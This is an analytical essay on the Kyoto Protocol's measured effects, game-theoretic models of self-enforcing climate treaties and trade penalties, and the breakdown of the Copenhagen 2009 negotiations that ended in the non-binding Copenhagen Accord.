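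If every clean development credit had been worthless and had replaced a real cut at home, the loss would have been 0.3 Gt a year. That would have cancelled a little under half of the saving if the caps lowered emissions by 7 per cent (roughly 0.7 Gt a year), and all of it if they lowered emissions by only 2.85 per cent (just under 0.3 Gt). The real loss must have been smaller, because some projects did reduce emissions and some buyers had spare allowances. Still, the quality of the credits could matter as much to the final result as the dispute over the size of the domestic effect.

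Joint implementation, which paid for projects in other capped countries, carried a different risk. The host had to give up one of its own units for each credit, but a host with a huge surplus lost nothing by doing so. Morel and Shishlov found that the former communist countries, apart from Croatia, sold part of their surplus directly or converted it into joint implementation credits. Normally only governments could trade the original units, but companies in the EU's system could use the credits. Conversion therefore opened the surplus to new buyers, and even a weak project was enough to convert it.

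### The world total and the case for Kyoto

Global greenhouse gas emissions rose by 37 per cent between 1990 and 2010, according to Morel and Shishlov. The 36 countries under the caps produced 24 per cent of the 2010 total, so even a 7 per cent reduction in their emissions would have lowered the world's by less than 2 per cent, before counting any leakage to countries without caps. With the United States and Canada included, the caps would have covered 39 per cent of the 2010 total.

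Michael Grubb, an energy and climate policy professor who edits the journal *Climate Policy*, thinks this comparison leaves out the treaty's effect on the countries that stayed in it. He points out that emissions in the European Union and Japan in 2008–2012 were at least 20 per cent below the central projections made after governments adopted the treaty in 1997. Compliance cost the EU less than 0.1 per cent of its economic output and Japan even less, a quarter to a tenth of what many experts had predicted. He sees these efforts as evidence that legal commitments influence governments.

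The 20 per cent gap between forecast and outcome is much larger than any of the better estimates of Kyoto's effect. It also includes everything the forecasters got wrong, and nobody in 1997 had forecast the 2008 financial crisis. The low cost may mean that policies were cheaper than economists expected, or that governments had to do less.

Changes in energy use give Grubb's argument better support. Morel and Shishlov calculate that cleaner energy accounted for about 45 per cent of the separation between economic growth and emissions in the fifteen older EU members. In Japan it accounted for about 80 per cent, until the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 almost wiped out the gain. In the United States and Canada its contribution was marginal. One would expect this pattern if caps had pushed governments towards cleaner energy. However, most of the change in Western countries was a switch from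 oil to gas, which companies also had commercial reasons to make.

Kyoto may also have cut emissions indirectly, by prompting national policies. *Dōmo arigatō Kyoto*, a paper on lessons for the Paris talks, describes the treaty's direct effect on domestic cuts as unclear and attributes the cuts mainly to domestic policies, above all the EU's emissions trading system. But the EU linked that system to Kyoto's units, and Japan and New Zealand also built policies around the treaty's framework. If European governments would not have set up a carbon market without a cap to meet, part of that market's effect is due to Kyoto.

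None of the statistical studies can measure any effect Kyoto had on countries without caps, as Almer and Winkler acknowledge in a footnote. If the treaty raised public concern about climate change everywhere, it would also have lowered emissions in those countries, and comparing capped countries with them would understate Kyoto's effect.

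## Why states stay out of deep agreements

Most of the countries that kept their Kyoto caps had to do little to meet them. The United States and Canada would have had to make large cuts or pay a lot, and the United States refused its cap while Canada left the protocol. Economic theory had predicted this kind of result. No world government can force a state to sign a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett developed the idea in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), which reduces it to a game simple enough to work by hand.

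### Ten states and a costly cut

Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the state that makes it 3.5 and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of 1. Cutting therefore leaves a state 2.5 worse off, whatever the others do. Without a treaty, no state cuts and each gets 0. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, and the total is 65.

In Barrett's version, states first choose whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to cut emissions, while each outsider decides alone and so does not cut. Barrett also assumes that members always keep their promises, so any failure must come from states staying out, not from cheating.

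If the treaty has *k* members and they all cut, each member gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*. The members gain by cutting only if there are at least four of them.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Only the treaty with four members is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing to cut emissions, so they stop, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. If a fifth state joins, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. In any larger treaty, a state gains 2.5 by leaving, because the others still have enough members to continue. A treaty of all ten would lose members until four remained. Each of those four would get an eighth of what each outsider gets, so every state wants the treaty to exist but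 would prefer others to be its members.

If the cost of a cut rises to 9.5, members gain only when all ten cut, and each then gains 0.5. All ten join because the rest would stop cutting if any state left. But the total gain is only 5.

| Cost of a cut | Stable number of members | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
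| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Barrett concludes that states can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. His conclusion concerns the share of the possible gain that a treaty captures, not the total gain. Four states making cheap cuts achieve five times as much in total as ten states making expensive ones.

The number of countries predicted to join a treaty depends on the models' assumptions. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of the field, shows that if the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, no more than three countries join, whatever the size of the costs and benefits. Kyoto's caps applied to 36 countries at the end of the first period, and many other treaties also have far more members than these models predict.

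### Minimum participation rules

A treaty could try to keep all ten states in by taking effect only if every one of them ratifies. If cuts cost 3.5, a state that refused would get 0 instead of 6.5, so each would seem to have good reason to join.

If one state refused, the other nine would not want to apply the rule, because they could each get 5.5 by rewriting the treaty and going ahead without that state. The refuser can work this out in advance. The threat to stop is credible only with a minimum of four, because the three states left after a refusal really would stop. Barrett notes that most treaties attract more members than their minimum, and infers that the rule usually helps states coordinate and does little to deter free-riding.

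Kyoto's Article 25 fits that explanation, because it allowed the protocol to take effect without the United States. When the United States refused to ratify, other countries went ahead, and it still had no reason to join.

### A loss for staying out

Suppose instead that outsiders suffer a loss. A state that leaves the ten-member treaty gets 9 minus the loss, while one that stays gets 6.5, so any loss above 2.5 makes full membership stable.

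Trade restrictions are the usual way to impose such a loss, and the loss grows with the number of countries applying them. If each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.4, an outsider facing four members loses 1.6 and stays out. Facing seven members, it loses 2.8. It would get 7 − 2.8 = 4.2 outside and 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 inside, so it joins, and so do the rest. A minimum participation rule of seven helps because it keeps the treaty from starting while outsiders would rather wait. The states then face a coordination problem, in which each wants to join if enough others do, instead of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by refusing whatever the others do.

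The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer bars members from trading in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, with countries outside the treaty, as an opinion article by Barrett and others in The Jordan Times explains. A country that stayed out lost access to the members' market and supplies, and a manufacturer gained little by moving production there.

The penalty was only one reason for Montreal's success. Barrett argues that the benefit of banning these chemicals was so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The harder tasks were making the ban attractive to poorer countries, which required payments, and keeping production from moving to non-members. Kyoto's negotiators could have copied the trade rule, but cutting emissions did not offer such a favourable balance of costs and benefits.

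More recent evidence comes from the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended Montreal's limits to hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* uses synthetic control and finds a sharp reduction under Kigali and no measurable effect under Kyoto or the Paris Agreement. It attributes the difference to Montreal's ability to deny benefits to particular countries. That may be right, but hydrofluorocarbons also come from fewer industries than carbon dioxide does, and it is hard to separate the two explanations by comparing treaties.

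Kyoto had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out. Ferdi's *Rethinking climate change governance*, a set of slides on Barrett's work, gives two reasons. Kyoto limited only the emissions a country produced, while Montreal limited both production and consumption of the chemicals it covered. A limit on consumption has to count imports, so it already involves border controls. Kyoto's negotiators also left enforcement until after they had settled the caps. The only benefit the treaty reserved for members was the right to trade emission units, which was worth nothing to a country with no cap to meet.

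Adding trade penalties to Kyoto might not have been enough. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members also lose from restricting trade with a large economy outside the treaty, which can retaliate.

### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed a way around this problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of the agreement he describes each keep a minimum domestic carbon price, through a tax or tradable allowances, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A tariff based only on the carbon in imported goods would put little pressure on outsiders, because much of what a country emits does not come from making exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates.

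Nordhaus considers whether the United States would join, assuming that all other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is 25 dollars a tonne. His other figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Join, no tariff | Stay out, no tariff | Join, 4% tariff | Stay out, 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
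| Effect on trade | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Net result | −1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is 8.2 billion dollars a year better off outside an agreement with no tariff, which Nordhaus calls a Kyoto-type regime, but 44.1 billion better off inside one with a 4 per cent tariff.

He then simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for 15 countries and regions. With no tariff, none of them joined at any carbon price. At 25 dollars a tonne, a 1 per cent tariff left six regions outside, and a tariff of 3 per cent or more secured all the gains available from cooperation. At 50 dollars, a 6 per cent tariff left two outside. At 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in, because most countries preferred paying it to making such expensive cuts. Penalties therefore make deeper agreements possible, but only up to a limit.

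Canada, the only country to withdraw from Kyoto, joined the club in 88 per cent of the simulations with a tariff, compared with 83 per cent for the European Union, 73 per cent for Japan and 70 per cent for the United States. No region joined more often, probably because Canada trades so much. But its main trading partner is the United States, so tariffs from a club without the United States would have hurt Canada much less.

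These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate and that a country gains by imposing a small tariff. More than two-thirds of the change in the American trade balance sheet comes from taxing other countries' goods, and that income would shrink as more of those countries joined. Nordhaus also acknowledges that uniform tariffs would conflict with existing trade law and proposes amending it. His simulations show that a modest penalty could be enough, but not that governments would agree to impose one.

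### Full compliance with shallow promises

All 36 countries that remained under Kyoto's caps met them, which looked like evidence that states keep their promises. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes had argued something similar about treaties in general. They observed that treaties rarely provide for sanctions and that members rarely use them, and concluded that states comply mainly because of an international norm of compliance.

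Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance may be high because states avoid "deep cooperation". A deep commitment requires a state to do much more than it would have done anyway, and a shallow one requires little or nothing more. States comply with shallow commitments without any threat, but they avoid deep ones because they are unwilling or unable to enforce them. We can therefore learn little from a record of full compliance until we know what members would have done without the treaty.

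Barrett takes a position between the two. His game assumes the compliance norm that the Chayeses describe, yet the treaty keeps only four members out of ten, because the norm applies only to members and no norm obliges states to join. He also argues that a penalty strong enough to stop a member from leaving would stop it from cheating, because cheating can't harm the others more than leaving would. Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because the others notice immediately when a state refuses to join, but a member that cheats benefits from their cuts until they find out.

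Kyoto's record largely supports the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states tend to comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Most countries that kept their caps met them without needing emission units from abroad. The United States and Canada had agreed to deep cuts, but the United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew. Their absence helped make compliance perfect among the countries that remained.

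The argument fits the negotiations less well. Some governments accepted tougher targets in 1997 than the chairman had drafted for them, and much of the caps' shallowness came later, from the American refusal to ratify, the Bonn concessions and the financial crisis. Negotiators also created penalties for missing the caps, which would have made little sense if they had expected every cap to be easy to meet.

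A shallow treaty can still be the better choice. In the ten-state game, suppose the cheapest measures come first, so that half a cut gives every state half the benefit of a full cut (0.5) and costs the state making it a quarter as much (0.875). If all ten states make half a cut, each gets 4.125, for a total of 41.25. If four states make full cuts, the total is 26. A state could still gain by leaving the shallow treaty, but only 0.375, compared with 2.5 for leaving a treaty that requires full cuts, so a small penalty or even the embarrassment of leaving might be enough to keep it in.

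Barrett (2002) argues in *Consensus Treaties* that countries often do better with a treaty that all of them accept, even if it requires less of each. Harstad finds the same trade-off when he varies how much weight members give to one another's interests. At most three countries join if members give those interests full weight, five at half weight, and nine at a quarter. Members do better in the larger, shallower treaty unless there are few countries left to attract or many would have joined anyway.

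### Repeated dealings

Barrett's four-member result assumes that if a state leaves a large treaty, the others keep cooperating without it. But governments deal with each other year after year, and a state might stay because it fears that leaving would end everyone's cooperation.

If that fear is justified, a state in the ten-state game that stops cutting gets 9 for one year and then 0 every year afterwards. If all ten keep cutting, each gets 6.5 a year, so a state would continue to cooperate even if it valued next year's gains at only 28 per cent of this year's.

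Barrett objects that the other nine would not carry out the threat, because each would give up 5.5 a year to punish one state. A milder punishment would make the offender cut alone for a year while the others paused. Each of the others would then get 1, but could get 6.5 by forgiving the offender and resuming their own cuts at once. In a world of four states the same punishment is credible, because forgiving would give each of the others only 0.5. This brings the limit back to four.

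Other economists make a different assumption about what happens after a state leaves. Harstad describes models in which states are farsighted: they expect one departure to lead to others until the group reaches a stable size. In the ten-state game, a member of a treaty of eight would know that treaties of seven, six and five are unstable, so its departure would eventually shrink the treaty to four members. It gets 4.5 by staying and would get 4 by leaving, so it stays. Sakamoto and Traeger (2022), in *Self-enforcing stable sets*, also find that foresight can support efficient coalitions.

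Members can also threaten an absent state with a shorter agreement. If a state stays out, the rest sign for a single period, hoping it will return. They then invest less in clean technology, because a country that has already invested will face a tighter cap in the next negotiation. The lower investment hurts the absent state, in some of Harstad's cases enough to make it join.

Kyoto offers some support for both views of what happens when a state leaves an agreement. After the United States refused to ratify, the others carried on, as Barrett assumes, and the United States faced no visible penalty. But Canada, Japan and Russia all declined caps for the second period, which looks more like the slow unravelling in the farsighted models. The order of events alone cannot show that the American absence caused this.

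### Criticism of the targets themselves

Some critics think Kyoto's mistake was the form of its commitments. Nordhaus objects that giving each country its own target turns the negotiation into a division of a fixed total. If three regions agree to share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any other division can be overturned in the same way. With a single carbon price, countries negotiate one number and all take on the same obligation.

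David Victor, a political scientist, argued in 2001 that the market in emission units was badly designed and impossible to enforce. Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner, two British academics, argued in 2007 that governments had borrowed the model of targets and timetables from treaties on simpler problems such as ozone. Barrett also came to favour breaking the problem up. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, he proposed separate standards for particular industries, enforced by trade restrictions where goods such as aluminium are heavily traded, with aid to help developing countries comply. He also proposed duties to fund research and criticised Kyoto for failing to stimulate it directly.

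These proposals could have made an agreement cheaper or easier to negotiate, but changing the kind of commitment does not remove the reason to stay out. In Nordhaus's simulations, every member has the same carbon price, yet no country joins without a tariff on non-members. Industry agreements discourage staying out more effectively because their trade penalties can hit the firms concerned.

### Domestic conflict, and three decisions

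The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reject the assumption that free-riding between states drives climate policy. They argue that the main conflict is inside each country, between the groups that would gain from climate policy and those that would lose from it. On this view, a government acts when the groups that would gain prevail, largely regardless of what other governments do.

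Speeches are poor evidence for choosing between the two accounts. A steel company that would lose from a carbon cap will complain that its Chinese competitors don't have one, whether or not that is why it opposes the cap. Changes of government are better evidence because they change which groups have influence but leave the country's costs and benefits roughly the same.

By that test, domestic conflict best explains the American decision. Bill Clinton signed the treaty and George W. Bush rejected it, though the exemption for developing countries had not changed. Free-riding theory also predicts that a country outside the treaty will want it to go ahead, because that country benefits from others' cuts, but many American opponents doubted that those cuts were worth anything. The theory does help explain the Senate's unanimous vote, because senators who otherwise disagreed all objected to exempting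 competitors.

Canada is an even clearer case. In Barrett's game, Canada has no reason to join a treaty that its largest trading partner had already rejected, yet Jean Chrétien's government ratified it. Stephen Harper's government, which had different supporters, withdrew nine years later. The game does explain why leaving was so easy, because the other members' caps did not depend on Canada's and it lost none of the benefit of their cuts.

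Japan's decision to decline a second cap fits Barrett's game best. Japan had met its first cap, so inability to comply does not explain the refusal, and neither does a long campaign against the treaty. In the game, members stop cutting when too few others take part to make it worthwhile, and by then the United States was outside the treaty and Canada was also refusing another cap. The European Union continued anyway. The game predicts this only if Europeans expected to benefit more from cuts or had stronger domestic support for making them. Harstad adds that a member state cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the rest of the Union has joined.

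## The two-track negotiation that broke down at Copenhagen

Kyoto's first caps ended in 2012. In Montreal at the end of 2005, the protocol's members opened talks on the next caps, as Article 3 required. The United States had never joined the protocol and could not take on a cap under it, so governments later opened a second set of talks under the 1992 climate convention, which the United States had ratified. They planned to finish both sets of talks at the Copenhagen summit in December 2009.

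### The Bali plan

The first track was a working group of Kyoto's members whose main task was to set new caps for industrialised countries. Developing countries belonged to the group, but nobody expected them to accept caps in it.

The second track began as four workshops on long-term cooperation. At Bali in December 2007, governments turned it into a formal negotiation among all members of the convention, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), the fullest record of the Copenhagen summit. Under the Bali Action Plan, the new working group had to cover emission cuts, adaptation to climate change, finance and technology, and agree on a "shared vision" that included a long-term global goal for cutting emissions. Both tracks had two years to finish.

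The deadline was tight because a treaty agreed in December 2009 would have had three years to enter into force before the first caps ended, and Kyoto had taken more than seven years.

The Bali plan was also less settled than the Berlin Mandate of 1995, which had fixed in advance which countries would have caps. After Bali, governments still disagreed about whether to amend Kyoto or replace both tracks with one new treaty. *The Making and Unmaking of the Copenhagen Accord* (Rajamani, 2010) lists three disputes that remained open on the eve of the summit: the future of Kyoto, the legal form of any new agreement, and how differently it should treat rich and poor countries.

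### Why each side waited for the other

Most developing countries negotiated as a bloc called the G77 and China. They wanted new Kyoto caps for industrialised countries and a separate agreement under the convention. Two agreements would preserve the line between countries with and without binding caps.

Industrialised countries would not settle their new caps in the Kyoto track alone, because they argued that the caps would achieve little unless the United States and the large developing countries also took part. The table lists the main positions.

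| Group | Kyoto track | Convention track |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A basis for a broader binding agreement | American targets and action by the more advanced developing countries |
| Australia, Japan, Canada and allies | A foundation for a single new treaty | That single treaty, with all major emitters in it |
| United States | No role, as a non-member | Targets defined by national law, and outside checks on China's |
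| China, India and most developing countries | Deeper caps for industrialised countries | Money and technology, without binding caps for themselves |
| Small island states | Deeper caps for industrialised countries | A second binding agreement covering all major emitters |

Several governments made their offers conditional in this way. The European Union would cut emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 unconditionally, and to 30 per cent below if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries also acted. Australia offered cuts of 5, 15 or 25 per cent below 2000 levels, with the two higher figures depending on how much others did. Russia offered 10 to 15 per cent under Kyoto but 20 to 25 per cent under an agreement in the convention track.

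Each side in these talks would have lost leverage by moving first, though a conditional offer can draw others in. Agreeing to new Kyoto caps would have bound the Europeans and Japanese again with the United States still outside, and left them less to trade for Chinese and Indian commitments. China and India would likewise have had less to trade for new caps if they had already accepted commitments under the convention. The Europeans were also waiting for an American commitment that depended on the US Congress, which took no part in either track.

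By mid-2009 the negotiating text under the convention was nearly 200 pages long, with thousands of brackets marking disagreement. Five governments (Australia, Costa Rica, Japan, Tuvalu and the United States) had submitted complete drafts of a new agreement to meet the convention's six-month notice rule. When the summit began, governments still had not agreed that there should be a new treaty.

Leaders lowered their aims before the Copenhagen summit opened. According to *Copenhagen and the Consequences*, Denmark, the host, had planned for a binding treaty built around the largest emitters. That plan was set back in the autumn, when it became clear that the US Congress would not pass a climate bill in time. By mid-November world leaders were publicly saying that a binding treaty was out of reach, and many delegates hoped instead for a political agreement in December and a treaty in 2010.

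### From the leaked draft to the stalled texts

The summit opened on 7 December under Connie Hedegaard, a Danish minister. Papua New Guinea immediately called for decisions by a two-thirds majority instead of consensus. The members of the convention had never agreed on the voting rule in their draft rules of procedure, so they decided by consensus, and a handful of objectors could block any decision. Changing this also needed consensus, which Hedegaard's consultations did not produce.

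The next day *The Guardian* published a leaked draft agreement that the Danes had reportedly shown to selected governments in November. Rajamani writes that the draft fitted poorly with the state of the negotiations and that others saw it as biased towards the United States. Other groups began writing their own texts, and some of those leaked too.

On 9 December Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, asked for formal talks on the five draft agreements. The small islands and several other vulnerable countries supported it. China, India and Saudi Arabia, which opposed any new protocol, blocked the request, and the drafts went onto the following year's agenda.

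On Monday 14 December the African countries and the least developed countries, backed by the rest of the G77, called for a halt to everything except the talks on new Kyoto caps, in protest that ministers' informal discussions had covered only the convention track. A negotiator from a developed country complained that the protesting countries did nothing but "block any progress for procedural reasons". Each side was trying to delay the other's track, as one would expect from their positions.

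Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, replaced Hedegaard as president on 16 December, as the leaders' part of the summit began. That day the Danes announced that they would present two compromise texts, one for each track. Many governments refused to work from any text the working groups had not written. A plenary scheduled for 1 p.m. opened at 10 p.m., and its chair explained that Rasmussen was "consulting on how to conduct consultations".

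Rasmussen gave way on Thursday 17 December. Delegates went back to the working groups' texts and split into drafting groups, which met into the night. They also argued about whether to form a "friends of the chair" group, a small set of governments that a chair invites to settle the hardest points. The European Union, Japan and many others wanted one, but Sudan, Bolivia and Venezuela feared it would shut them out. When the drafting groups reported at three on Friday morning, most had made little progress, and more than a hundred heads of state and government were in the city to sign an agreement.

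### The leaders' agreement

Rasmussen then organised a negotiation among leaders alongside the official one, without the conference's authorisation. Rajamani counts 28 participants, including all the major emitters and representatives of the African, least developed and small island countries. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, was also present. None of the participants came from ALBA, an alliance of left-wing Latin American governments that included Venezuela, Bolivia and Cuba. Rajamani suggests that Rasmussen left these governments out because their positions might have prevented any deal, and that he misjudged the risk that they would reject it afterwards.

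An account in The New York Review of Books describes the rest of Friday. President Barack Obama arrived that morning and went straight into a meeting with about twenty other leaders, then spent an hour with China's premier, Wen Jiabao. Obama mainly wanted more outside scrutiny of China's emissions. Wen showed his displeasure by sending increasingly junior officials to later meetings.

Obama then walked uninvited into a meeting between Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and the five countries finished the text. According to World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen ends in disappointment* (2009), none of them had a Kyoto cap, and no European leader was among them. As a compromise on scrutiny, developing countries would check their own actions and report on them every two years, and other countries could examine the reports through "international consultations and analysis", a phrase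 nobody had yet defined. Obama announced the agreement and flew home, and many delegates first learned of it from the internet.

### The last plenary

The closing plenary began at three in the morning on Saturday 19 December. Rasmussen presented the text, now called the Copenhagen Accord, and gave delegates an hour to read it and decide.

Tuvalu's delegate said that his country's future was "not for sale". Bolivia objected to having only 60 minutes to decide on millions of lives. Venezuela's delegate raised a bloodied hand and asked whether sovereign states had to bleed to be heard. Sudan's delegate compared the Accord's values to those behind the Holocaust, and several governments demanded that he withdraw the remark. Rajamani lists Sudan as a member of the leaders' group, so exclusion from that group does not explain every objection.

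Most governments spoke in favour of the Accord. All the developed countries supported it, as did the spokespeople for the small islands, the least developed countries and the African countries. Grenada, which spoke for the islands, said that its prime minister had taken part and that the process was "sincere and legitimate". An American delegate later put the number of opponents at "five or six".

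That was enough to prevent adoption. At about eight o'clock Rasmussen suspended the meeting, and Ban helped look for a solution. At 10:35 a vice-president proposed a decision in which the conference merely "takes note" of the Accord, with the text attached and its supporters listed. Delegates agreed, then argued for hours about what support would mean. China's delegate doubted the legal significance of associating with a text negotiated by a "very small group", although China's premier had been in that group. The conference extended both working groups for another year and closed at 2:14 p.m.

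### What the Accord contained

The Accord is about three pages long. It is a political document and binds nobody in law.

| Subject | What the leaders agreed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Global goal | Keep warming below 2°C, and consider 1.5°C in a review by 2015 | A date for global emissions to peak, or a target for 2050 |
| Developed countries | Each submits a 2020 target for Appendix I by 31 January 2010 | Binding caps, and a common base year or accounting rules |
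| Developing countries | Each lists its planned actions in Appendix II | Any required amount |
| Finance | Nearly 30 billion dollars in total for 2010–2012, and a goal of 100 billion a year by 2020 | Each country's share, and most of the rules for managing the money |
| Checking | International review of developed countries' targets, and of developing countries' actions that foreign money supports | Any penalty for missing a pledge |

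The leaders left both appendices blank for governments to fill in. Each developed country now chose its own target, base year and accounting method, whereas Kyoto had converted a negotiated percentage into a fixed number of tonnes. The United States had been the most prominent advocate of this bottom-up approach.

Finance came closest to what delegates had asked for. The Accord's 30 billion dollars over three years matched the call by the head of the UN climate secretariat, on the first day, for about 10 billion a year in quick funding. *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle* (Lin and Buhi, 2010) describes the Accord as a legal obligation to transfer hundreds of billions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with the Accord's status. The 100 billion was a collective goal, it could come from private as well as public sources, and the leaders tied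 it to meaningful action and openness by developing countries.

Some governments wanted to use the money to reward support for the Accord. Senegal's delegate argued in the plenary that a country that rejected it should not receive the funds. A European Commission official later said that such countries might not qualify, though Britain did not intend to apply that test. Cuba and Sudan saw the money as blackmail and bribery.

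### What the pledges added up to

Daniel Bodansky's *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, published by the American Society of International Law, reports that by 10 February 2010 more than ninety countries, which produced over 80 per cent of the world's emissions, had written to the secretariat to submit plans, to associate themselves with the Accord, or both. China, India, Brazil and South Africa submitted plans but did not expressly associate themselves with the Accord, which their own leaders had finished.

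The main pledges for 2020 were hard to compare:

| Party | Pledge for 2020 |
|---|---|
| European Union | 20–30% below 1990 |
| Japan | 25% below 1990 |
| Russia | 15–25% below 1990 |
| Australia | 5–25% below 2000 |
| United States | 17% below 2005 |
| Canada | 17% below 2005 |
| China | Carbon dioxide per unit of economic output 40–45% below 2005 |
| India | Emissions per unit of economic output 20–25% below 2005 |
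| Brazil | 36–39% below the projected level |
| South Africa | 34% below the projected level |

The size of the American pledge depended on the base year. Measured from 1990, it was a cut of about 4 per cent by 2020, less than the 7 per cent the United States had accepted at Kyoto for 2008 to 2012. China's pledge limited emissions per unit of output, so its total emissions could still grow. If its economy tripled between 2005 and 2020, China could meet its target with emissions 65 to 80 per cent higher.

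In November 2010 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its first assessment of the "emissions gap", the difference between the emissions the pledges would produce and those consistent with a likely (better than 66 per cent) chance of staying below 2°C. UNEP found that the pledges would probably leave a gap. In the studies it reviewed, staying below 2°C generally required global emissions to peak before 2020 and then fall substantially.

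In March 2010 the British economist Nicholas Stern put the preferred level of global emissions in 2020 at around 44 Gt, but estimated that they would be nearer 50 Gt even if every government kept its pledge. The gap of almost 6 Gt is larger than the carbon dioxide that the United States emitted in 1990. He thought that emissions might have been above 50 Gt without the Accord, so the pledges were probably of some use. The International Energy Agency assumed that governments would act on them cautiously and projected long-term warming of about 3.5°C.

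### Did China or the United States prevent a treaty?

The best-known accusation came from the writer Mark Lynas, who was in the room for the leaders' talks. In an article quoted in Physics Today's *How and why did China wreck the COP15 climate deal?* (2009), he claimed that China had blocked the open negotiations for two weeks and then insisted on a weak deal so that Western leaders would take the blame.

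Other evidence supports part of Lynas's account. Papua New Guinea complained in the final plenary that some developing countries had sent "public servants" to negotiate in place of their leaders, and that these officials had struck out much of the substance. China also opposed a new protocol from the start. But Lynas's claim about motive is his own interpretation. Ritter (2010) replies that eyewitness accounts are partial, that China's position was no more of a problem than several others, and that Western governments seemed badly prepared for it. Chinese obstruction also cannot explain the failure of the Kyoto track, because China was among the countries pressing hardest for new caps there.

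The case against the United States begins with Congress. Obama went into the summit unable to credibly promise more than Congress would pass, and the climate bill was still in the Senate. According to Dialogue Earth's *When elephants fight*, Senator John Kerry came to Copenhagen to reassure delegates that Congress would act, and pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate emissions if it did not. A report from the Fridtjof Nansen Institute, a Norwegian research centre, analyses the summit as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at once and can sign only what both will accept. Obama's insistence on scrutiny of China fits this analysis well, because the Senate had demanded commitments from developing countries since its 1997 resolution.

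Uncertainty about the American target also affected other countries. Canada's letter to the secretariat tied its target to whatever the United States enacted, so a Senate vote could decide both countries' pledges.

Christoff (2010), in *Cold Climate in Copenhagen*, argues that domestic institutions and circumstances constrained both the United States and China, and that these constraints amplified long-standing weaknesses in the UN process. Christoff's explanation for the absence of a treaty is the most convincing. The United States would not bind itself while China's commitments were voluntary and hard to check, and China had little reason to accept a binding limit when the United States, the richest large emitter, had refused one for twelve years. Either government's refusal alone would have left a treaty without one of the two largest emitters. Lin and Buhi observe that both governments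 protected their bottom lines and frustrated other countries.

### The chair, the consensus rule and the deadline

Denmark made mistakes that better preparation might have avoided. The secret draft damaged trust in Denmark, the change of president came at a very bad time, and the dispute over the compromise texts took up most of a day when only three days remained. Rasmussen had little experience of international politics. The organisers had also accepted 40,000 applications for a building that held 15,000.

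But a chairman's text was a reasonable idea. Some delegates thought that ministers could not negotiate from the bracketed drafts and that a compromise text was the only way out. Raúl Estrada's list of targets had worked at Kyoto, but he had led those talks for more than two years, and governments had already agreed that the result would be binding targets for a known list of countries. Rasmussen had neither advantage. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The International Climate Change Regime* also rejects poor chairing as the main cause and describes the problems of the UN talks as more fundamental.

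The consensus rule kept the conference from adopting the Accord, but it was not why the Accord lacked binding caps. If Papua New Guinea's proposal had been in force and all 194 members had voted, 130 votes would have been enough to adopt the Accord, and five or six opponents could not have stopped it. Adoption would have given the Accord's funds and new institutions a firmer basis, but the leaders had already removed binding caps from the text. A vote also could not have bound the United States or China to a treaty, since each would still have had to ratify it.

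The deadline was tight, though not much tighter than Kyoto's. Governments took 32 months from the Berlin Mandate to the protocol, and allowed 24 months from Bali to Copenhagen. Obama took office less than a year before the summit, so a later date might have helped the climate bill. Bodansky doubts that more time would have produced more agreement. If world leaders could not do better in person and under intense public attention, he writes, it is hard to see how mid-level officials would do better soon.

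### The case that the summit partly succeeded

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who attended as a government delegate, called the result of the UN negotiations worse than his "worst-case scenario" (Dimitrov, *Inside Copenhagen*, 2010). But he thought climate policy as a whole was healthy, because regional, national and local governments were steadily doing more without a global treaty.

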